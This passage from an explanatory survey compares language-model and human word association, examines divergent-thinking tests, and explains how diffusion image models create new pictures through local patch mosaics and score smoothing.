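Modularity measures how sharply the network divides into separate groups:

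$$Q = (\text{share of links inside groups}) - (\text{share expected by chance})$$

The chance figure is the share of links that would lie inside groups if links fell at random while each word kept its number of links. With the animals in one group and "moon" and "tide" in the other, four of the five links lie inside groups, so $Q = 0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22$. Adding a link between "cat" and "tide" halves $Q$ to 0.11.

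Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* that studies have generally found more creative people to have semantic networks with shorter paths, more clustering and lower modularity. This fits Mednick's theory well, since short paths put remote ideas within a few steps. But the word lists depend on how people search their memory as well as on the memory itself. Beaty and Kenett describe people alternating between working through one category, such as farm animals, and jumping to another. Someone who jumps more often would produce lists that seem to come from a better-connected memory, even if their memory were ordinary.

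### Embeddings and attention

The distance between a language model's embeddings of two words is a poor guide to whether people associate them. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) reports that in 2017 Aida Nematzadeh, Stephan Meylan and Thomas Griffiths compared people's word associations with the nearest neighbours in two well-known sets of embeddings and found a low overall correlation. One difficulty is that the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, while associations often run one way. "Stork" makes many people think of "baby", but the reverse is rare. A complete language model doesn't have this problem, because the probability of "baby" after "stork" can differ from the probability of "stork" after "baby".

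Attention, the step that mixes information between tokens, is closer to what psychologists mean by recalling something. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each available token, and turns the comparisons into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, q\cdot k_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

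The product $q\cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key are alike, $v_i$ is the value of token $i$, and $\beta$ sets how much more weight the best match gets than the others. In standard attention, $\beta$ is one divided by the square root of the number of entries in each key.

This formula matches one from research on memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores a set of patterns and, when given a damaged or partial pattern, settles into the stored one most like it. It retrieves memories by their content, much as a few notes can bring back a whole song. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that retrieval in a modern version of Hopfield's network follows the same rule as attention. The current token's query acts as the partial pattern, and the other tokens are the stored patterns.

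Suppose a query matches three stored items with strengths of 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network retrieves a mixture. With $\beta = 4$, the best match gets 98%, so the network retrieves it almost alone. Ramsauer and colleagues found that some parts of a trained network average over many tokens, while others concentrate on a few.

Attention, however, searches the text in front of the model, so it is only partly comparable to a person searching long-term memory. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, which determine which queries match which keys and, in the layers between attention steps, add information that the text doesn't contain. If a story mentions a vicar and then a table, attention can use "vicar" when processing "table", but "altar" becomes likely only because the model learned in training to connect such words.

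A language model learns its associations in training, mostly from text, and many current models learn from images too. A person may also associate "table" with the smell of polish, or with an argument over dinner twenty years ago and how it felt. Free association, in which people say whatever a word brings to mind, is a fairly direct way to look for this difference.

### Associations to emotional words

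Vintar and Javoršek chose 40 emotional Slovenian words, the 20 most positive and 20 most negative they could match to an existing collection of human associations. The collection holds over 60,000 answers from 1,396 people to 1,000 words. The researchers then prompted three models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Slovenian model called GaMS) for associations with each word and took three answers per word.

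The overlap with human answers was 23% for Claude, 18% for Llama and 14% for GaMS. For comparison, people's own answers typically overlap by no more than 40%. The unusual answers also differed. One person answered "truth" with "no diaper", which rhymes in Slovenian. Others answered "winner" with an Abba song, "shot" with Sarajevo, and "mom" with "sleepless". For "dangerous", people gave "man" and "dog", while the models kept to words such as "risky" and "hazardous".

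The models' answers to negative words were also more negative than people's. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's answers averaged 0.37 and the models' between 0.25 and 0.29. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is partly because people often answer with an opposite, such as "life" for "death", which the models almost never did.

Some of the variety in the human answers comes from the study's design, because the collection has about 60 answers for each word, from many different people, but only three from each model. A fairer test would compare one person with one model, or a crowd with many varied samples from models. A system trained on text could also produce most of the odd human answers, since songs, rhymes and the siege of Sarajevo all appear in text. One person answered "mom" with "Mari", a woman's name, which a model could also produce, but not by remembering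 its mother.

### Chains of association

It is hard to tell from a single answer where a train of thought would go next, so Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, tested models with chains of associations. They call the method PACE (Parallel Association Chain Evaluation). They gave each of 30 models 110 starting words. For each one, the model produced three associations and extended each into a chain of 20 words, including the starting word. Each word was supposed to follow from the one before it.

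They scored a chain by how far each new word lay from all the earlier ones:

$$\text{PACE} = \frac{\bar d_2 + \bar d_3 + \dots + \bar d_L}{L-1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of words in the chain, and $\bar d_i$ is the average semantic distance from word $i$ to all the words before it. The distance between two words is $1-\cos(w_i,w_j)$, where the cosine measures how alike their embeddings are. For example, the chain "rock", "pebble", "beach" might have distances of 0.3 from rock to pebble, 0.6 from rock to beach and 0.5 from pebble to beach (these numbers are invented). "Pebble" contributes 0.3 and "beach" contributes 0.55, the average of 0.6 and 0.5, so the chain's score is the average of these two contributions, 0.425. A chain that keeps returning to ideas close to its first words gets a low score.

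Qiu and Hu compared the models' chains with existing chains from a representative sample of American adults and from professional actors. The leading models scored about the same as the general sample, and the actors scored higher than both. The best human chain scored 0.85 and the best model chain 0.83. The gap between the worst chains was much larger, with the human chain scoring 0.35 and the model chain 0.69. The models were more consistent, which raises their average but not their best score.

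People also linked words in more varied ways than models did, including by sound. Both people and models more often followed a word with one that commonly accompanies it ("dog" to "bark") than with one of the same kind ("dog" to "cat"). But Vintar and Javoršek found that models mostly stayed with words of the same kind. The studies used different languages, prompts and models, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

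### Naming unrelated words

Researchers who compare people with models have made the most use of the Divergent Association Task, or DAT. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and takes only a few minutes. The psychologist Jay Olson developed it during postdoctoral work at Harvard, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. The usual score uses the first seven valid words, which leaves some room for misspellings:

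$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl(1-\cos(w_i,w_j)\bigr)$$

This is the average distance between all pairs of the $n$ words, multiplied by 100. If a list had only three words, with cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 between them, the distances would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score would be 80. "Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer", so they add more to the score.

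Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro scored about the same as the human average. GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at the highest temperature they tried, better than 72% of the people. But none of the models they tested, released between January 2023 and June 2025, reached the average of the higher-scoring half of the people.

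In *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, however, Dawei Wang and colleagues found that models were no more creative on average than varied samples of people, and that the most creative people again outperformed the models.

Newer models score higher. Schapiro and colleagues ran the DAT on a large set of models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 91.7. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected scores from 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions, who averaged 80.9 with a standard deviation of 6.6. If those scores follow a bell curve, the better half of people average about 86, and only about one person in twenty would beat GPT-5.4's average. The two groups of researchers scored the lists slightly differently, so this comparison is rough. Even so,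 the finding that no model matches the better half of people is probably out of date.

Size explains some of the improvement. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and asked each for 700 lists. Larger models scored higher, but each further increase in size raised scores by less. The gains also levelled off when the models wrote film synopses.

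A model's rank also depends on the test. Schapiro and colleagues gave the same models PACE, on which GPT-5.4 scored 0.727 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.744. A model can be very good at listing unrelated words but only average at moving away from a starting point.

### New uses for a shoe

The DAT measures only distance, but an original idea usually has to serve a purpose. In the alternate uses task, participants suggest unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and judges or a trained program rate how original the uses are.

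Studies comparing language models with people have had contradictory results. Domanti and colleagues list one in which 42 psychology students scored higher than GPT-3 on originality but lower on usefulness. In another, 100 people and six chatbots performed equally well overall, although 9% of the people did better than the chatbots. In a third, three chatbots scored above the average of 256 people, but the best people matched or exceeded them. The disagreement is not surprising, because the models, the raters and the people's motivation all varied (several studies paid online volunteers).

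Domanti and colleagues tested whether a model's originality depends on the shape of its semantic network, as a person's seems to. They compared 81 psychology students with 81 separate chats with GPT-4o. The students and GPT-4o named animals, fruit and vegetables, gave free associations to "building" and "notebook", and suggested uses for a shoe and a fork. Two judges rated the uses without knowing which came from a person. The researchers split the students at the median into a more creative and a less creative half.

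| Measure | GPT-4o | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average originality | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Originality of the three best ideas | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| Number of ideas | 43.8 | 12.2 | 19.1 |
| Average path length | 4.38 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Modularity | 0.692 | 0.666 | 0.662 |

Domanti and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4o would fall between the more and less creative students on every measure. Its originality did, slightly above that of the less creative students, but its network was more rigid than either group's, with longer paths and a sharper division into clusters. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the model's sampling settings and the effect of tiredness or low motivation on the students.

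The originality result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers divided the students by their originality scores on this same task, so any model that performed near the human average would score between the two halves. GPT-4o also gave more than three times as many ideas as the less creative students, and the best three of 44 ideas will usually beat the best three of 12, even if the typical idea is no better. The students had three minutes for each object, but nobody enforced that limit on the model.

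The network figures also need careful interpretation. These networks link two words when the same participants tend to name both. The students' links reflect differences between 81 people's memories, while GPT-4o's reflect differences between 81 samples from one set of weights. GPT-4o's long paths may therefore reflect how its answers vary from chat to chat as much as how its knowledge is organized.

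### Training models to associate

If remote association is a skill, developers might be able to train it directly. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tried this with the board game Codenames. One player sees which words on the board are targets and gives a single clue, and a partner guesses the targets from it. "Platform", for example, could link a chair, an altar and a stage. The researchers used reinforcement learning, as in preference training, but the game supplies the reward, so nobody has to judge what is creative.

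When the model gave a clue, a second model guessed, and the reward was:

$$r = \frac{\text{targets guessed}}{\text{all targets}} - \frac{\text{non-targets guessed}}{\text{all non-targets}} - \frac{\text{guesses not on the board}}{\text{all guesses}}$$

On a board with four targets and three other words, a clue that led to three targets and one wrong word would score $0.75 - 0.33 = 0.42$.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, though mostly by small amounts. Its accuracy on the Remote Associates Test, for example, rose from 34.3% to 35.1%. It solved 20 of 30 competition mathematics problems, down from 24 before the training. The smaller models gained more in reasoning than in creativity, and their vocabulary on the DAT shrank. In the smallest, the share of different words across 100 lists fell from 20% to 10%.

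The training may not have required very remote associations. The researchers built the boards from topics, so a set of targets might be "tide", "wave" and "salt", for which "ocean" is a good but obvious clue. The harder boards used rarer words, such as "pelagic" and "benthic", which test vocabulary more than remote association. Deshpande and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't run a version without the associative part, so some of the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general.

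In *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) rewarded associations more directly. They had language models grade each output for the novelty, number, variety and detail of its associations, and trained three models to raise those grades. Storytelling scores rose by 10% to 13%. Two of the models also improved at programming, by 7% to 8%, while the third got slightly worse.

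The graders' scores correlated fairly well with human ratings of creativity (0.78). But another language model judged the finished stories, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using similar models for training and evaluation is somewhat circular. The programming results are more convincing on this point because a program either passes its tests or fails them. However, they do not show that better association caused the improvement, because the trained models were compared with the same models before any of this training.

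### Does a high score mean creativity?

A higher DAT score shows that a model is more creative than most people only if the test measures the same thing in both. Even in people, the evidence that it measures creativity is modest. Schapiro and colleagues report that DAT scores correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with scores on the alternate uses task. Those scores correlate at only about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements, which means they account for about 4% of the variance.

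Plainly uncreative procedures can also score very well. A simple program by Schapiro and colleagues, which chooses words by the distances between their embeddings, scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database. When they used a newer set of embeddings for scoring, no family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature.

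Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried to rule out arbitrary answers by asking models for ten words without asking that the words differ from one another. Those lists scored lower, so the models were responding to the instruction. But this doesn't answer the objection from random nouns, because a model's ordinary list is far from a random sample of the dictionary. If random sampling can get the highest score on a test, the test measures only novelty, which is half of the standard definition of creativity.

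Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word to the test and asked for nouns that are far from each other in meaning but still related to the cue. Smaller models often scored as the most creative on this version, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue. The change makes sense in theory, but Schapiro and colleagues found that scores on the new test did not significantly predict how well models did at creative writing.

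The original DAT did predict models' creative writing, with correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 across the three rankings. Better models tend to be better at everything, so the researchers also removed the part of each ranking that a test of general knowledge and reasoning could predict. The DAT still correlated with what was left, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68. The Remote Associates Test looked useful before this correction, but its correlations then fell to between 0.08 and 0.28, so for models it is mostly another test of general ability. PACE had some of the highest raw correlations, and after the correction it was still significantly correlated with two of the three rankings.

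If a model has a high DAT score, readers or automated judges will probably like its stories. But neither the DAT nor the other tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were when it got the same open-ended request repeatedly. GPT-5.4, which had the highest DAT scores, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40 of its lists, even at a temperature of 2. In the earlier study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

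Training after pretraining seems to raise models' scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for a list of unrelated words, while reducing the variety of words across lists. Schapiro and colleagues compared five pretrained models with the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

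Mednick's theory describes this case better than the test scores do. A person usually takes the DAT once, without practice, and an unusual list suggests a flat hierarchy, with many remote ideas within reach. Forty lists from GPT-5.4 show a steep hierarchy with an unusual word at the top. Mednick thought a person with a steep hierarchy like this could still be creative, because "quasar" would be rare among other people's answers, but the word is no longer rare if millions of people ask the same model.

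## How image models build new pictures from pieces of old ones

Combination follows association, and researchers understand it best in small diffusion models, where they can predict a finished picture almost pixel by pixel. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out that training rewards a diffusion model for accurately estimating the noise in a picture. But a model that made the best possible estimates for its training pictures could only reproduce those pictures. Anything new in its output must therefore come from falling short of its training objective, and it is not obvious why this should produce sensible pictures instead of rubbish.

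### Why a perfect model would only copy

During training, engineers fade each picture and add noise to it:

$$x = \sqrt{a_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$$

Here $y$ is the original picture as a list of pixel values, $x$ is the noisy version, $\eta$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noising stage $t$ advances. When $a_t$ is 0.64, for example, each pixel is 0.8 times its original value plus 0.6 times a random number. When $a_t$ reaches 0, only noise remains.

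To go in the other direction, the program needs the score function. The score of a noisy picture is the direction of change that would raise its probability fastest, given which noisy pictures are common at that stage. Estimating the score and estimating the noise come to the same thing, because the score is the expected noise multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-a_t}$. For a training set of pictures $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the ideal score has an exact formula:

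$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i - x\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert x-\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert x-\sqrt{a_t}\,y_j\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)}$$

Each term $\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i - x$ is an arrow from the noisy picture to a faded training picture. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y_i$ rather than of some other training picture, so the weights add up to 1. The ideal score adds up these arrows in proportion to their weights, which pulls $x$ towards all the training pictures. The weights have the same form as those in attention and in modern Hopfield memory networks. The closest match gets the most weight, and its share grows as the noise decreases.

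A small example shows why the pull settles on one picture. Suppose there are two one-pixel training pictures, with values of −1 and +1, and the noisy pixel is currently at 0.2. Ignoring the fading, the weight on +1 is $1/(1+\exp(-0.4/v))$, where $v$ is the variance of the noise. That is 60% when $v$ is 1 and 98% when $v$ is 0.1. The pull also moves the pixel closer to +1, which increases the weight on +1 and strengthens the pull further. Kamb and Ganguli describe this as positive feedback. With real pictures it starts early, because pictures with thousands of pixels lie far apart. Collecting more pictures would hardly help, since the number needed to prevent the feedback grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

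### Two constraints that prevent copying

Kamb and Ganguli looked for an explanation in the design of the networks. Many diffusion models use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This makes them local, meaning that the noise estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it. It also makes them translation equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts, the estimates shift with it, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best noise estimates a model could make under each constraint and under both together.

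Equivariance alone adds very little novelty. The best model with only this constraint behaves as if its training set contained every shifted copy of every picture, so its output is still a copy of a training picture, perhaps shifted.

Locality alone has a much greater effect, because each pixel now has its own set of weights. The weights depend on how well the patch around the pixel matches the patch at the same place in each training picture. A pixel in the top left corner can come to match one training picture while a pixel in the bottom right comes to match another. The model could join the sky of one photograph to the beach of another, but each would stay in the position it had in its original photograph.

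With both constraints, the weights cover every patch from every position in every training picture, so any part of a new picture can resemble any part of an old one. But neighbouring patches overlap, so they cannot vary independently. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, each pixel ends with exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch most similar to the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

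Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model without the constraints would return one or the other. A local model with patches of three by three pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels in its patch. A great many pictures meet this condition, and most are arrangements of blobs and stripes, which appear in neither training picture.

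### A ring of eight pixels

An even simpler case, small enough to count by hand, is a ring of eight pixels, each either 0 or 1, with a single training pattern, 00001111. A stricter rule replaces the real condition on patches and requires every window of three neighbouring pixels in a new pattern to occur somewhere in the training pattern.

Shifting the training pattern around the ring gives 8 patterns, but the window rule allows 46. The training pattern contains the windows 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. It lacks 010 and 101, in which a single pixel sits between two of the opposite kind, so the rule allows any pattern whose blocks are all at least two pixels long. Two of these patterns are uniform. Another 40 have one block of 0s and one of 1s, since there are five ways to choose the lengths and eight positions for each. The last four are the shifts of 00110011. Excluding the training pattern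 and its shifted copies leaves 38 new patterns.

If each window also had to stay where it was in training, a model trained on one picture could produce only the original pattern. With locality alone, a model needs at least two training pictures to mix anything.

The numbers grow quickly on larger rings if the training pattern is again half 0s and half 1s:

| Pixels in the ring | Shifted copies | Patterns the window rule allows | All possible patterns |
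|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 46 | 256 |
| 16 | 16 | 2,206 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 32 | 4,870,846 | 4,294,967,296 |

A single training pattern of 32 pixels thus leads to nearly five million patterns with familiar parts, or about one in nine hundred of all possible patterns. The constraints allow many new patterns while excluding most of the noise.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends this explanation to models whose pictures consist of discrete tokens, using a similar count of possibilities. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take $2^{784}$ forms, but a patch of three by three can take only $2^9$, or 512. A modest training set can therefore easily include nearly every plausible patch but almost none of the plausible pictures. According to the paper, the explanation should weaken for small training sets if the patches are large or each token has many possible values,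 because a good match for a patch is then hard to find.

### How well the theory predicts real models

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, which they trained on four standard collections of small pictures. They gave the same static to a trained network and to their formula, then compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel using $r^2$, which is 1 when the predicted picture accounts for all the variation in the network's picture. They also measured how well the ideal score, which only copies training pictures, predicted the network's pictures. The $r^2$ values are medians over 100 pictures.

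| Training pictures | ResNet: theory | ResNet: copying | UNet: theory | UNet: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The copying columns matter because a high $r^2$ can be easy to get. Shirts look alike, so even a formula that returned an existing shirt scored 0.80 against the UNet. CIFAR10 is the most convincing case, since its pictures vary widely and the theory still did more than twice as well as copying. Predicting individual pictures is also a demanding test, because a theory could easily get the general look of a model's output right without predicting which picture a particular piece of static will become.

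The formula needs a patch size for each stage of the process, and Kamb and Ganguli chose the sizes that best matched the trained networks' behaviour. The patches start large and shrink to three by three pixels. The theory therefore explains what a network produces given its patch sizes, but not why the network uses those sizes.

The UNet's faces were also an exception, because the version of the theory that keeps patches in their original positions predicted them better (0.90) than the version that lets patches move (0.85). Eyes and noses occupy much the same place in every CelebA picture, and the UNet's field of view, unlike the ResNet's, is wide enough to include the picture's edges, which it can use to determine a pixel's position. Edges also matter for the digits. When the researchers made the edges wrap around, so that the left side continued into the right, the ResNet produced something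 more like a texture than a set of digits.

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw extra limbs, a well-known fault. The networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same static. In the later stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the estimate for one part of the picture doesn't take into account how many legs are forming elsewhere. The ring has a simpler version of the same fault. Its training pattern contains one block of 1s, but 00110011 has two, and a three-pixel window is too narrow to rule this out.

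Most well-known image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture and so breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unaltered formula with an existing UNet that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR10. The median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the mosaic the formula predicted, and others were coherent but looked nothing like it. In the largest group, the network had apparently carved a recognisable object out of the predicted mosaic, often by separating it from a smoother background. There is no theory yet of how attention does this.

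These were small models that made pictures of about 32 by 32 pixels. Some accepted a label such as "truck", but none took a written description. A commercial generator that draws a detailed street scene from a paragraph of text is a very different system, and nobody has predicted its pictures this way. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from the same patch mechanism and seeks a more general theory, in which a few parameters would replace the details of the training data.

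### Is locality really the cause?

Locality clearly plays some part in the creativity of diffusion models. But later work suggests that it is too strong to call this creativity an inevitable consequence of their architecture, as Quanta Magazine (2025) did when it reported the result. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba and colleagues independently built a similar patch-based formula, and the pictures it produced also resembled those of trained networks.

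Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it comes from the pictures, not from the convolutional design. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels tend to have similar colours, so they are the most useful ones for removing noise. The best linear denoiser, a simple formula with no convolutions, also relies mainly on nearby pixels, which supports this explanation. In specialised collections of pictures, the pixels that matter change drastically. The formula that Lukoianov and colleagues built on this idea matched a trained network's scores better than earlier formulas did.

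Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the statistics of the training pictures nor the size of the patches is enough to explain what a model draws. They trained several versions of a UNet on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each version from the same static. The usual version has three pooling layers, which shrink the picture so that later filters cover more of it, and it drew fairly realistic new faces. A version with four pooling layers mostly copied training pictures, and one with two drew badly distorted faces. The training pictures were identical, so their statistics cannot explain these differences. A fourth version, which computed fewer features at each position, drew blurred faces. Patch size cannot explain the blur, because this version used patches of the same size as the usual one.

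Levine and Weiss also tried non-convolutional networks in which any pixel could influence any other. One with hidden layers 1,000 units wide copied its 1,000 training pictures. Narrower ones, with 500 or 100 units, produced new pictures with less detail. So locality is only one way a network can fall short of the ideal score. They conclude that the way a network falls short has to suit the kind of picture it is meant to draw, and that slightly different designs often fail to suit it. This considerably weakens the claim that the network's creativity is "inevitable". Engineers settled on the usual UNet after years of trying designs and keeping those whose pictures looked good, so some of what appears to be the network's creativity results from human selection.

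Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues had already offered another explanation of why this kind of network does so well, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representation* (2023). They found that such networks remove noise by breaking a picture into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and suppressing the weak ones. They also trained two networks on sets of faces with no picture in common. When the sets were large enough, the two networks turned the same static into nearly the same new face, so that face cannot depend on any particular photograph. This is consistent with a mosaic theory, because small patches from two large collections of faces will be much alike, but it is then misleading to ask which photograph a patch came from.

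There may also be a stage at which no local method works. According to *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, a local denoiser is adequate in the early and late phases of denoising but must fail in a narrow transition between them. Experiments on handwritten digits located this transition. Kamb and Ganguli's theory uses larger patches in the early stages, which may be how it gets past the transition.

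### When copying gives way to new pictures

Whether a network copies its training pictures also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained UNets on between 128 and 32,768 grey faces and examined the output throughout training. They counted a new picture as a copy if the nearest training face was less than a third as far from it as the second nearest. Good faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying started later, after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping between these two points gives good faces and no copies. If the training set is large enough for the network's capacity, copying never starts.

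Bonnaire and colleagues found that networks trained on larger sets of pictures began copying later, even when every training step used the whole set, so that each network had processed each of its pictures equally often. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain when copying begins. The researchers think larger sets delay copying because networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones. The smooth part of the ideal score is much the same for any large sample of faces, while the jagged part depends on the particular pictures in the sample.

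Zhengdao Chen of Google has worked out what a smooth score does to the finished picture. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, returns to a world of one pixel with training values of −1 and +1. Late in the process, the ideal score switches abruptly at zero, from a pull towards −1 to a pull towards +1. A network has difficulty learning such a sharp switch, particularly under weight decay, a common technique that keeps the network's internal numbers small. It learns a gentler slope, and a pixel at $x$ then ends at

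$$x_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} x/(1-\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le 1-\delta \\ \pm 1 \text{ (whichever is nearer)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the score gets smoother. If $\delta$ is 0.5 at the moment when the pixel is at 0.2, the pixel finishes at 0.4, a value that neither training picture has. If the pixel is at 0.8, it finishes at exactly 1, which is a copy. When $\delta$ is 1 the score is the abrupt one, and every pixel off zero becomes a copy. The same smoothed model therefore produces both copies and new values, depending on the static.

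*Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026) explains how this kind of interpolation could produce realistic pictures, even though averaging two photographs of cats pixel by pixel gives only a double exposure. In its account, realistic pictures lie on a thin sheet, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. Smoothing hardly weakens the pull towards the sheet, which is already smooth, but it greatly weakens the jagged pull along the sheet towards particular training pictures. The process should therefore reach the sheet but stop between the training pictures. Chen's proofs mostly concern evenly spaced points on a line, and the experiments use simple curves, so applying this explanation to pictures of cats is still an extrapolation.

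The number of training pictures also affects what a model generates. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) explains this effect with the theory of associative memory, treating generation as an attempt to recall a training picture. In a Hopfield network, each stored pattern lies at the bottom of its own valley, and recall starts from a damaged version of a pattern and moves downhill. If the network stores too many patterns, new valleys form whose lowest points match none of them. Memory researchers call these points spurious states and long regarded them as a defect.

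Pham and colleagues found the same thing in diffusion models. They trained models on increasingly large sets of pictures, generated many pictures from each model, and looked for duplicates. They classed a picture as memorised if it recurred in the output and was also in the training set. If it recurred but wasn't in the training set, they classed it as spurious, because the repetition showed that it had a valley of its own. They classed pictures with no duplicates in either set as generalised. As the training sets grew, memorised pictures gave way to generalised ones, and spurious pictures were most common around the changeover. One spurious picture showed a shirt with a single sleeve, though the shirts in the training set had two sleeves or none.

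The one-sleeved shirt is new but not much use, and the model returned exactly the same shirt repeatedly. This shows that a model can begin to produce new pictures by failing to recall old ones, before its output has any real variety. Pham and colleagues could not search for duplicates on this scale in Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, so they measured how steep the valley was around individual pictures. The intermediate cases included near-copies of a training picture in which the rug or the curtains had changed. They regard these only as possible spurious states. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), which presents the same research, adds that the work does not prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

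### Combining whole objects

So far the pieces have been patches of pixels or whole training pictures. But someone who asks a generator for an astronaut on a horse wants it to combine an astronaut, a horse and the act of riding. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studied a very simple version of this problem, using computer-drawn scenes of simple objects to test whether a model could draw more objects in one scene than any training picture contained.

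Only some of the models could. In those, the score at each location in the picture depended only on nearby pixels and on the part of the request about that location. Bradley then forced this structure on a model that had failed, and it succeeded. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the structure changed the result. It also means that the kind of independence that produces a third trouser leg is useful when someone wants an extra cube. A purely local rule cannot account for the fact that trousers have two legs while a scene can contain any number of cubes.

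*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a method that finds reusable concepts in a trained model and combines them in ways absent from the training pictures. This is close to Boden's combinational creativity. The method also occasionally produced parts that looked new, by interpolating between familiar ones.

### Comparison with human collage

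In July 2026, Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* presented Chen's work as a strong reply to the idea that image generators are collage machines. A value halfway between two training pictures belongs to neither, so it can't have been cut and pasted from them. But the patch theory supports the collage idea more than the article suggests. Kamb and Ganguli's formula keeps the entire training set and fills in each pixel from the best-matching patch, and it predicts most of what small convolutional networks generate. So "collage" describes these networks' pictures fairly well, though not how the networks produce them.

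A computer technique from 1999 is a closer comparison than paper collage, and Kamb and Ganguli mention that it is similar to their own formula. Alexei Efros and Thomas Leung wrote a program that extended a sample of texture, such as brickwork, one pixel at a time. For each new pixel, it searched the sample for places with similar surroundings and copied the pixel at the centre of one of them. Few people would call the extra brickwork creative, but a diffusion model that shrinks its patches as it goes can produce a new face by a related procedure.

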